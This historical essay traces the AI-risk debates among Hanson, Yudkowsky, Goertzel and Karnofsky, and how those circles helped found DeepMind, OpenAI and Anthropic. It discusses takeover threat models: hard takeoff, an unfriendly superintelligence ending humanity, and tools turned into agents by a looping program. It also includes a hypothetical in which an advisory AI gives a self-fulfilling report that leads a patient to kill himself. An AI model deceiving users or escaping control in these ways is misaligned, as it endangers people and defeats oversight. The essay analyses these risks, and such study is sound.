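Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the length of their debate suggests. Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best maker of a product, such as lawnmowers or mobile phones, gets ahead of its competitors. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It stays smaller if information leaks, or if firms share standards or need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson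 was not sure he understood recursivity, and he did not see why an AI's advantage should accumulate faster than that of a team of people with tools.

A small model, which neither of them used, shows why it matters. Let *L* be the logarithm of a project's lead over the rest of the world. Each month the project's own work adds *a* to *L*, and other people's copying removes a share *λ* of *L*, so the lead stops growing when *λL* = *a*. Suppose the project would double its lead every month if nobody copied it. It then ends up four times as capable as everyone else if *λ* is a half, and about a million times as capable if *λ* is 5 per cent. With recursivity, a larger lead also speeds up the project's work, which adds a further *ρL* each month. If *ρ* is greater than *λ*, the lead never levels off.

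In these terms, Hanson thought *λ* was large and *ρ* small, and Yudkowsky thought the reverse. History offers some support to both. Hanson granted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, a complete victory. The first farmers and the first industrialists won by much less. He attributed these smaller margins mainly to information leaking more easily than it used to, which he took as a good sign for the future.

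The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument is the one from the human brain to a single machine. Humans overtook chimpanzees as a species rather than individually, over tens of thousands of years and largely by copying one another, which is the leakage Hanson was describing. The world economy also fits poorly with the claim that feedback either dies away or explodes, because it has fed its output back into production for centuries and grown fairly smoothly.

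However, none of Hanson's historical examples involved a mind that could redesign itself. Engelbart's failure is good evidence about people with better tools, but Yudkowsky's claim was about such a mind. Three changes in the growth rate are also a small sample for predicting a fourth.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also sometimes misunderstood each other. Hanson first used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe a machine's values, and that a mind more powerful than all others could still be Friendly if it did not kill people or order them around. Hanson reworded his post. The confusion reflected a difference in their concerns, since Hanson, as an economist, worried about a monopoly whoever held it, while Yudkowsky hoped to create a benevolent one.

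AI developers now use AI to write much of their code, so it contributes to AI research, as Yudkowsky expected. But people still have to do the work it cannot do. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. Rival companies have also improved more or less together, which supports Hanson's view. The strongest test of Yudkowsky's model will come when machines do nearly all of the research.

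### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel became the Institute's director of research in 2007, according to Timelines. The next year the Institute and his company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI from Novamente's software. Google's summer programme for student programmers supported 11 interns. Despite his title, Goertzel never directed any of the Institute's research except OpenCog. Support faded after Michael Vassar took over from Tyler Emerson in early 2009, and Goertzel gave up the title in 2010 but stayed on as an adviser. He thought all this was ordinary for a small organisation.

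When Ben Goertzel wrote about his AI project on his blog, readers influenced by the Singularity Institute filled the comments with hopes that the project would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". He replied on 29 October 2010 with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which IEET, a think tank founded by Bostrom and James Hughes, reprinted.

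The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AI might wipe out humanity, but he rejected "highly likely". He could not find a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from what people around the Institute had said and written:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
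2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether enough intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He did not think values were fragile, because they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but only after a machine had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected gradual progress until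 then. He thought nobody could say much about how a takeoff would end before experimenting with early systems.

His answer about values is the least convincing. People can change their values a great deal and still care about the result, because they make the changes themselves, but the Institute feared a machine with a slightly wrong copy of human values and no reason to correct it. His doubts about a takeoff are stronger, because he was right that nobody could estimate its probability with much confidence.

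The argument also needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each a three-in-four chance, independently of the others, should give the conclusion about 32 per cent, and someone who gives each an even chance should give it about 6 per cent. A reader can therefore find every premise plausible and still reject "highly likely". But even 6 per cent would be an enormous risk of killing everybody. Goertzel answered that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. That is true, but it leaves out the wide range of probabilities that are low but still unacceptable.

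He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which physicists revise from time to time, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. Even so, he believed it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public.

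Goertzel proposed to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and assistants for scientists, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and work out a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. He was more afraid of "nasty humans" misusing the early systems than of the systems themselves. He also thought holding back would do harm, because advanced AI could cure diseases. He told the people who accused him of planning a Holocaust that avoiding AI out of speculative fears would be "killing my grandma". Yudkowsky had used the same argument ten years earlier, about his own grandparents.

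### How the Institute's side replied

One reader on LessWrong could not understand why Goertzel was puzzled that his project alarmed anyone, since he accepted that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value. The main objection to his experiments was the one Yudkowsky had raised on SL4, that good behaviour in a weak machine is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. Goertzel's plan works best if AI improves slowly enough for people to learn from each generation about the next. The real disagreement was still about the speed of takeoff, as it had been when Goertzel identified it in 2003.

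Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written the argument down was fair in 2010, and the Institute acted on it. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, published several papers and introductions, and in January 2012 he began a written debate with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with points they agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad, that people can enhance themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity is on a risky course.

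In 2010 Goertzel listed Bostrom, along with Hanson and Kurzweil, among the well-informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) responded to a book by Bostrom, whom he now described as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps even its restriction to a few government-approved researchers. Goertzel's own position had changed much less.

### Karnofsky's advice to donors

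Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which looks for charities that do a lot of good with each extra dollar. People who followed its work kept asking about the Institute. In June 2010, on the GiveWell blog, he took the risks from AI seriously but did not think the Institute was a strong choice for donors. In May 2011 he discussed it by telephone and email with Jaan Tallinn, one of its main donors. (Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call.)

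In the transcript by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared himself to someone looking for a cure for his own terminal disease. Karnofsky thought the Institute's research was like designing Facebook before the internet, or even before the computer. He also asked why a machine that could predict the results of different actions should not simply report them.

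A year later, Karnofsky (2012) set out his case at length on LessWrong in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In one respect he was more pessimistic than the Institute. He thought that even if it designed a Friendly AI and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked its safety argument, switching the AI on would lead to disaster with a probability above 90 per cent. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and the Institute itself held that a small mistake would be fatal. He quoted Wei Dai's point, from SL4, that cryptographers still make mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice.

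Karnofsky preferred AI that worked as what he called a "tool", like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It does not drive the car, and it has no goal that deceiving the user would serve. He described software as working in two steps. The first calculates which action would do best by some measure, given a fixed set of data. If the second explains the result to a person, the program is a tool, and if it carries out the action, the program is an "agent". Since nearly all software could run as a tool, he expected the same of very advanced AI. He thought people could then use it to study how to make an agent safe, and that its help would probably make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. He complained that the Institute assumed AI would be an agent, and so encouraged the more dangerous kind.

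He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant. Machines already beat people at some tasks and were steadily adding others, so he thought there might never be a sudden jump to general intelligence. He also observed that programmers in practice judged the intelligence of an assistant such as Apple's Siri by how helpful it was.

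### Whether a tool stays a tool

Tallinn had raised the most practical objection in 2011, that anyone could connect a powerful adviser to a trivial "master" program that would repeatedly ask it for the best next step and carry out each answer. His example was a program that keeps asking which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person, although Google had been testing self-driving cars since 2009.

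Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky's published critique, which had sketched a program that runs through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can do this for hard problems, because there are too many actions. Mathematicians needed about 30 years and a lot of new computer code to show that a Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in 20 moves or fewer. A planner that beats humanity at such problems has to invent new methods, and the answers it finds will depend on how it searches as well as on what its user wants.

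Explaining the answer is difficult too. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and a person who is told that a protein will cure cancer may be unable to check the claim. If the programmers score the machine on how accurate its user's beliefs become, it can choose reports that cause themselves to come true. A LessWrong reader had suggested an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the report correct.

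Yudkowsky argued that deciding between a tool and an agent, and building either safely, would require the same experts the Institute wanted to hire. He did not claim that a tool was the wrong choice. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks a specialist in selling oranges could not help to sell bananas. He also denied that the Institute had neglected an obvious idea, saying that McCarthy, Minsky, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had not proposed it either.

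Muehlhauser added that agents would be more useful than tools, so even if the first six teams were careful, a seventh might not be. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument. He thought anybody reckless enough to launch an agent to win a race would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, because using it would slow them down. He preferred to rely on security measures to stop such people.

Later events support both sides. The large language models of the early 2020s mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky had predicted, and researchers could study them before anyone had built a superintelligence. The distinction between tools and agents was real, but it did not last because people wanted systems that would do the work. Companies turned the models into agents, often by the method Tallinn had described, in which a simple program repeatedly asks the model what to do and then does it.

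### The organisation under review

Karnofsky criticised the Institute itself at least as harshly as its arguments. He saw little published research, no clear way of measuring progress, and a belief in its staff's superior rationality that their achievements did not justify. A theft in 2009 had cost it more than a fifth of that year's budget. He had heard Thiel and Kurzweil speak at the Summits and did not think either agreed with the Institute. He suspected that they supported it for the Summit or out of a general interest in ambitious technology. He told donors that withholding money would probably help the Institute's mission more than giving would.

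Muehlhauser read a draft and conceded before publication that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or ones the Institute had not clearly answered. He then described in a comment under the post how comprehensively the Institute was changing. In the discussion of his longer answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, someone recalled that the board had expected donors to punish it for reporting the theft but had reported it anyway, partly because embezzlers often steal from several charities before one of them goes to the police.

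Karnofsky later changed his mind about the risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had once assumed experts must have good reasons for not worrying, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. After getting to know AI researchers, he concluded that no academic field had really studied the problem. By then he was helping to direct a large philanthropic fund, and he began to advocate spending money on the problem.

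### Four statements of purpose

American charities have to state their purpose on their tax forms. Timelines records how the Institute's answer changed.

| Years | Purpose stated on the form | Who ran the Institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The founders, with Emerson as executive director from 2004 |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and foster a community of researchers working on general and Friendly AI | Emerson, then Vassar |
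| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, foster research on safe AI, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology | Vassar, then Muehlhauser |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact" through research, publicity and advice, and build such a machine "as necessary" | Muehlhauser, then Nate Soares |

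In 2000 the Institute's whole purpose was to build an AI. Yudkowsky was even bolder in an April 2001 announcement, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, which gave the long-term aim as to "directly implement the Singularity". By 2013 building an AI had become the last item on a list, and the Institute might never need to do it. The 2007 statement fits with the Institute's hiring that year of a man who was already building general AI. The next statement, which puts theory first, dates from the year he gave up his post.

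The Institute's activities changed in the same direction as the wording of its tax forms, although the wording alone could reflect a new manager's preference. After dropping OpenCog, it spun off its rationality training as a separate organisation in 2012 and then gave up the Summit. Vassar left in 2012 to start a medical advice company.

The sale of the Summit had made a new name necessary, and on 30 January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would be called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some supporters might object that the name did not describe its work in detail, but in MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) Muehlhauser called the vagueness "a feature, not a bug", because researchers had told the Institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere with too narrow a name. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) introduced a website with research on the front page.

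### The turn to mathematics

On 13 April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The mathematical work had already begun. MIRI (2013) described a workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012 at which Yudkowsky met Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two mathematically minded Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

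They worked on a problem that any self-rewriting machine would face. Before it replaces itself, it has to decide whether to trust a successor that reasons much as it does. Logic makes this surprisingly difficult. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence that asserts its own falsehood.

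Christiano replaced truth with probability. The difficulty was a sentence *G* that means "the machine assigns *G* a probability below one half". If the machine knows that it assigns *G* less than a half, it must regard *G* as certainly true, and if it knows that it assigns more than a half, it must regard *G* as certainly false. Both cases contradict the probability it assigned. It can avoid the contradiction by assigning exactly one half, provided it is very slightly uncertain about its own probabilities and cannot tell whether the figure is a half or slightly less. The group proved that a consistent set of such probabilities exists, so a machine could in principle know its own beliefs almost perfectly. The proof gave no practical way to compute the probabilities and did not address whether the machine's goals were good.

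Yudkowsky's loss of faith in benevolent superintelligence explains why the Institute moved towards safety research, but not why it took so long. He had lost that faith by 2004 at the latest. In 2007 the Institute still promised to develop an AI. It helped to start OpenCog in 2008 and continued to run the Summit until 2012.

Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the Institute had to build a movement to get them. Although this could be an excuse for years of little research, it is at least partly true. Several of the larger donors first came across the Institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began in 2010.

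Karnofsky's critique probably sped up the change rather than caused it. The Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan already proposed hiring researchers to solve open problems in Friendly AI, and described the Summit as "beginning to yield a profit". But the workshop took place six months after his post, and an outsider can judge a list of theorems more easily than a community of rational people. Karnofsky continued to check on the work. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting that October in which he asked who was doing what. Christiano was still developing the results of the first workshop, and Yudkowsky was next going to write up the open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook.

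## From the lists to the laboratories: how the circles helped to start DeepMind and its rivals

In October 2013, when Karnofsky was asking MIRI who was working on what, the London company DeepMind was a few months from its sale to Google for about 650 million dollars. DeepMind wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a brain can do. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had reached their first major investor through the Singularity Institute's Summit.

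### Legg's theory of intelligence

Legg knew the transhumanists before he had a company. In October 2009 the successor to the Extropians list carried *ExtroBritannia*, a notice of his upcoming talk with a short biography. Legg, a New Zealander trained in mathematics, had written software, mostly for American AI companies, before starting a doctorate in 2003. Wood (2009), in *Machine super intelligence*, invited anyone interested to hear him at Birkbeck College in London, and filed the invitation under the UK Transhumanist Association. Legg planned to ask what had become of AI's original goal of building an intelligent machine. He also won a 10,000-dollar prize named after the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

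He had defended his thesis in Switzerland on 17 June 2008. *Machine Super Intelligence* (USI, 2008) lists his advisers as Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who both spoke at the Singularity Summit the following year.

The thesis is about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes. A program *ℓ* bits long gets a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so a program three bits shorter than another counts eight times as much. AIXI discards the programs that contradict its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over those that remain. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to check. *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008) studies when such agents learn to behave optimally and how far a real machine could approximate them, and ends by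 discussing what superintelligent machines would mean for the world.

The same mathematics gives a measure of intelligence, the subject of Legg's talk at the 2010 Summit. An agent's score is the sum of 2^(−*K*) × *V* over all computable environments, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes an environment and *V* is the agent's expected reward there. The score does not depend on whether the reward is good for anybody.

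In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg himself ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of engineered viruses. He thought the chance of badly designed AI wiping out humanity within about a year of reaching human level might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that nobody had a good estimate. But he doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe before building one, because researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how such a machine would work. Goertzel held a similar view. According to MIRI's list of recordings, Legg, Goertzel and Yudkowsky sat on the same panel at the 2010 Summit, less than three months before Goertzel published his attack on the "Scary Idea".

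### The way to Thiel

Few investors were interested in AI in 2010. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* investigation, that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. Hassabis then went to a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. He had been preparing for the meeting for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and he had once been the second-best player in the world under 14.

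Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Hassabis, tells it slightly differently in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. In his version, Hassabis met Thiel at the Summit and talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight without mentioning his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis made his pitch there. *Book Review*, a summary of the biography, adds that Legg had first brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky.

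The two accounts differ on where Thiel and Hassabis first talked, but in both, Yudkowsky introduced them. The accounts are not fully independent, since Hassabis gave interviews for both. Still, no one involved seems to have disputed the introduction, and Yudkowsky has little reason to want credit for it.

Thiel and his venture capital firm invested 1.4 million pounds, or about 2.25 million dollars. Mallaby says this bought half the company, a price he considers derisory, and that Hassabis accepted because there was "no plan B". Thiel's motives had little to do with safety. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography, attributes his interest partly to a taste for unfashionable bets, and says he stopped investing by late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby puts more of the blame on Thiel's partners, who kept asking what the product was. Thiel was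 funding both an institute that warned about superintelligence and a company that meant to build it. That fits his complaint at the 2009 Summit that technology was moving too slowly.

DeepMind's founders believed they were the right people to build AGI because they understood the dangers. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that understanding the dangers and building AGI anyway was not a contradiction, since the goal was to reduce the harms without giving up the benefits. The Institute had made much the same argument for building the first superintelligence itself. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused these conditions.

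Hassabis still uses the vocabulary of the Summits. In August 2026, as he prepared to hand over day-to-day control of DeepMind, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted him as saying that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

### Tallinn's two roles

Jaan Tallinn came to DeepMind from the worriers' side. He was still working at Skype in 2007 or 2008 when he found Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias, where they were mixed in with Hanson's. He told the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu that he wrote software to put the essays in order, show which links were worth following and cut off the comments where Yudkowsky had stopped answering. Yudkowsky still wrote faster than Tallinn could read, so Tallinn emailed him. Tallinn had been a sceptic until they talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport in March 2009,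 according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023).

Tallinn became one of the Institute's main donors and also invested in DeepMind. He missed the first round, but his fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He also served on its board. In his May 2011 call with Karnofsky, he said the world needed many more research groups that cared about safety, commercial or not, than the two to five he knew of. In the transcript by Karnofsky and Tallinn, he also guessed that if anyone made the Institute's work irrelevant, it would be neuroscientists or AGI startups, though he did not mention DeepMind, an AGI startup run by a neuroscientist.

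In an earlier interview with Hsu, Tallinn explained why he invested in AI even though he was afraid of it. He wanted a voice in the companies and wanted to displace investors who did not care about the danger. He tried not to speed the companies up, and said he was always a small investor.

Whether this works depends on what would have happened without the investor's money. If the company could easily have raised it elsewhere, a worried investor merely takes the place of an indifferent one, and research goes no faster. Otherwise, his money pays for research that would not have happened. If Mallaby is right that nobody else would have made Thiel's first investment in DeepMind, that investment did speed up research. Tallinn's stake, which was later and smaller, is easier to defend.

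Evidence that the voice achieved much is harder to find. Tallinn told Hsu in April 2026 that he did not think he could make an AI company do something it did not want to do.

### OpenAI as an answer to DeepMind

About two years after Thiel's investment, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference run by Thiel's fund, which had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and was silent for some time. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology and, according to Mallaby, later tried to buy the company. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk made a profit but was left with no control over it.

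At his birthday party in July 2015, Musk argued about AI with Larry Page, then the head of Google. Two guests described the argument to Metz and colleagues. Page expected people to merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best one won. When Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers his own species. Moravec had shocked Mark Dery with a similar view in 1993, but Page ran the company that owned the leading AI laboratory.

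A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who ran a programme for startups, and several researchers. They founded OpenAI at the end of the year. According to Fortune (2023), Musk imagined it as an open-source nonprofit that would counterbalance Google, and he competed with Hassabis to recruit its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Mallaby, who read emails between the founders that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, says the founders described Google as lacking virtue and themselves as the virtuous startup.

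DeepMind, whose founders feared superintelligence, had therefore frightened other people into starting a competitor. Legg had half expected something like this. In 2011 he wanted more people to know about the risk, but he was afraid that if the mainstream began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and begin an arms race.

The decision to start OpenAI was close. Altman recalled in Fortune (2025) that working on AGI in 2014 was so far outside the mainstream that it could end a career. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the founders wavered for most of 2015, partly because DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. DeepMind's lead was also a reason to start a rival.

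### Anthropic

Dario Amodei was one of the Institute's doubters on Karnofsky's call with Tallinn. He thought that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague ideas that they might not apply to whatever happened. He also suggested that Google or Facebook might discover something in the next few years that changed everyone's understanding of intelligent systems. When Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different, and that the steps people took to defuse it might be the ones "most likely to set off the bomb".

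Amodei later worked at Google and then at OpenAI, where he led the work on GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. He disliked OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which he thought was making OpenAI too commercial. He and some colleagues tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, and when this failed, they left. In 2021 about 15 of them founded Anthropic.

Semafor reports that Tallinn had met Amodei through MIRI and contacted him as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Tallinn eventually led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Leading that round is hard to reconcile with always being a small investor. He turned down a board seat because it would have conflicted with his work for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded to reduce risks from AI, and argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, instead.

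Chris Olah, another founder of Anthropic, has a weaker connection. MIRI's programme for the 2012 Summit lists a session with "Olah, Deming & Other Thiel Fellows", young people whom Thiel paid to pursue their own projects instead of going to university. The programme gives no first name, but this was almost certainly Chris Olah, who held one of the fellowships. His appearance is not evidence that the Summit influenced his career.

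Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. He was glad to see a company that focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation". His concern makes sense given the plan he attributes to Hassabis, which was to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. A laboratory two years ahead of everybody else can stop for two years and still be first. If a new competitor is only three months behind, the leader can stop for only three months, however careful the competitor is, unless they agree to stop together.

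Tallinn told Hsu that Hassabis's plan failed after OpenAI was founded, followed by Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Researchers and ideas moved between the companies, so none got far ahead, and a company that stopped would just drop out of the race. In 2008 Hanson had seen such leaks as a good sign, but they also left the leading companies little time to be careful.

### Did the worriers speed it up?

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get money when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also cites both companies as signs of Yudkowsky's influence. Altman was not a neutral judge, because Yudkowsky had been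 publicly accusing people like him of endangering everyone, and it was convenient to reply that Yudkowsky had helped.

The part about DeepMind is well supported, since Yudkowsky's introduction led to Thiel's money, but DeepMind might still have existed without him. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto published a program that recognised objects in pictures with surprising accuracy. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, offered them 12 million dollars. The three researchers held an auction instead, and stopped it at 44 million, with the bids still rising, because they wanted to work for Google. If Hassabis had failed to find an investor in 2010, he could have tried again in this much richer market, so the introduction perhaps saved DeepMind about two years. The field as a whole probably gained less, because Hinton's breakthrough did not come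 from the Summits or the lists.

For OpenAI, the main evidence of Yudkowsky's influence is Altman's word. Altman should know his own reasons, and even a modest influence can settle a close decision. Musk's fears also came partly from Hassabis, whom he had met through Thiel. But Google had already hired Hinton, so Musk might have wanted a counterweight to Google even if DeepMind had never existed. The claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" is much harder to believe, because people excited about AGI still need methods that work, and Yudkowsky did not supply them.

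There is better evidence that the companies made each other hurry. Mallaby says DeepMind was not very worried about OpenAI until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. When he visited Hassabis soon afterwards, Hassabis told him, "this is war." Google rushed out its own chatbot.

Going faster might still have been worth it if companies with no interest in the danger would otherwise have built the technology first. Mallaby found that every one of the early laboratories began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity. These laboratories hired safety researchers and talked openly about extinction, which a bank or an advertising business might not have done. But this defence assumes that the founders' worries changed how they behaved under competition, and some of the people who had worried longest no longer believed that they did.

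According to Quotewise, a collection of quotations, Yudkowsky said that a conference on what to do about the risk of an AI disaster had led to OpenAI, which he called "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". The founders feared that a secret elite would control AI, so they promised to share it. Yudkowsky thought the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely.

Tallinn told Semafor in April 2023 that "Plan A failed", referring to his attempt to steer the companies by investing in them. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful laboratory he had seen, but he was not sure that anyone should be doing such work. Three years later he told Hsu that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that a person can be fairly confident of affecting AI but have very little idea whether the effect will be good. Even safety research had helped companies build more capable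 systems. He had loved his first ten years in the field, when he talked to philosophers about the mind and backed crazy-sounding startups that made surprising progress. Now it was "just a job", and he spent his time explaining AI to politicians.

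## From 2013 to 2026: open opposition, and the argument over what the common origin shows

When MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, Yudkowsky still hoped that somebody could design a superintelligence that would be good for humanity. Ten years later he was asking governments to stop anyone from building one. By 2024 Perry Metzger, who had started the Extropians' email list, was chairing a Washington group that fought restrictions on AI. By then, critics of both men had begun to argue that the two sides shared one ideology and that their quarrel was a disagreement within it.

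### From Friendly AI to a ban

Friendly AI was a plan for engineers to design a mind from scratch, understanding it well enough to explain why its goals would survive self-improvement. In the AI that succeeded after 2012, a training program adjusts billions of numbers in a network until the network's output scores well, and nobody writes down the goals, if any, that result. Yudkowsky calls such a system a "black box". *Four Thinkers, One Question*, Stellar Moments' unsigned account (2026) of a debate he took part in that January, reports his view that the field's turn to black boxes derailed the original plan. Watching how people handled black boxes had also made him more pessimistic about transparent designs.

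His technical objection was the one he had made to Hibbard in 2006, that good behaviour in a weak machine does not show what a strong one will do. His strategy had changed more. He had once wanted a careful project to finish first, but by the 2020s the leading projects belonged to rich companies using the methods he trusted least, and MIRI's mathematical research had not produced a safe design for them to use instead.

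In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, more than a thousand people signed it at first, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres.

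Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, expanded the argument into a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want countries to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. In 2000 Yudkowsky had planned to evade a ban by moving his project to Australia or China, and the ban he now wants would have to cover both countries.

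Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose in their book has no end date, but that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

### Effective accelerationism and its lobby

The opposing movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began in May 2022 with a Twitter post by a user called Beff Jezos. He called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and later admitted the announcement had been partly a joke. *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing software and founded an AI hardware company called Extropic. The movement's name is a mocking reference to effective altruism. Its supporters came to include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup programme that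 Altman used to run.

E/acc's supporters think that people learn to handle a technology by using it, and that fear will stop useful inventions before anyone can learn. Verdon and another founder, who called himself Bayeslord, said they did not oppose research on making AI reliable but objected to letting fear guide policy. Bayeslord wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose." In the Proactionary Principle, More had made a similar case for "learning by acting." Yudkowsky's 2005 answer to More, that nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone, also applies to e/acc.

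In 2024 the movement acquired an office in Washington with Alliance for the Future, a nonprofit formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". Metzger was its chairman, and Verdon sat on its board. In its manifesto, the group warned that well-funded activists might "strangle AI in its crib". It argued that society has always dealt with the misuse of inventions "by banning the negative action, not the technology itself". For example, the law punishes someone who commits fraud by email, not the inventors of email.

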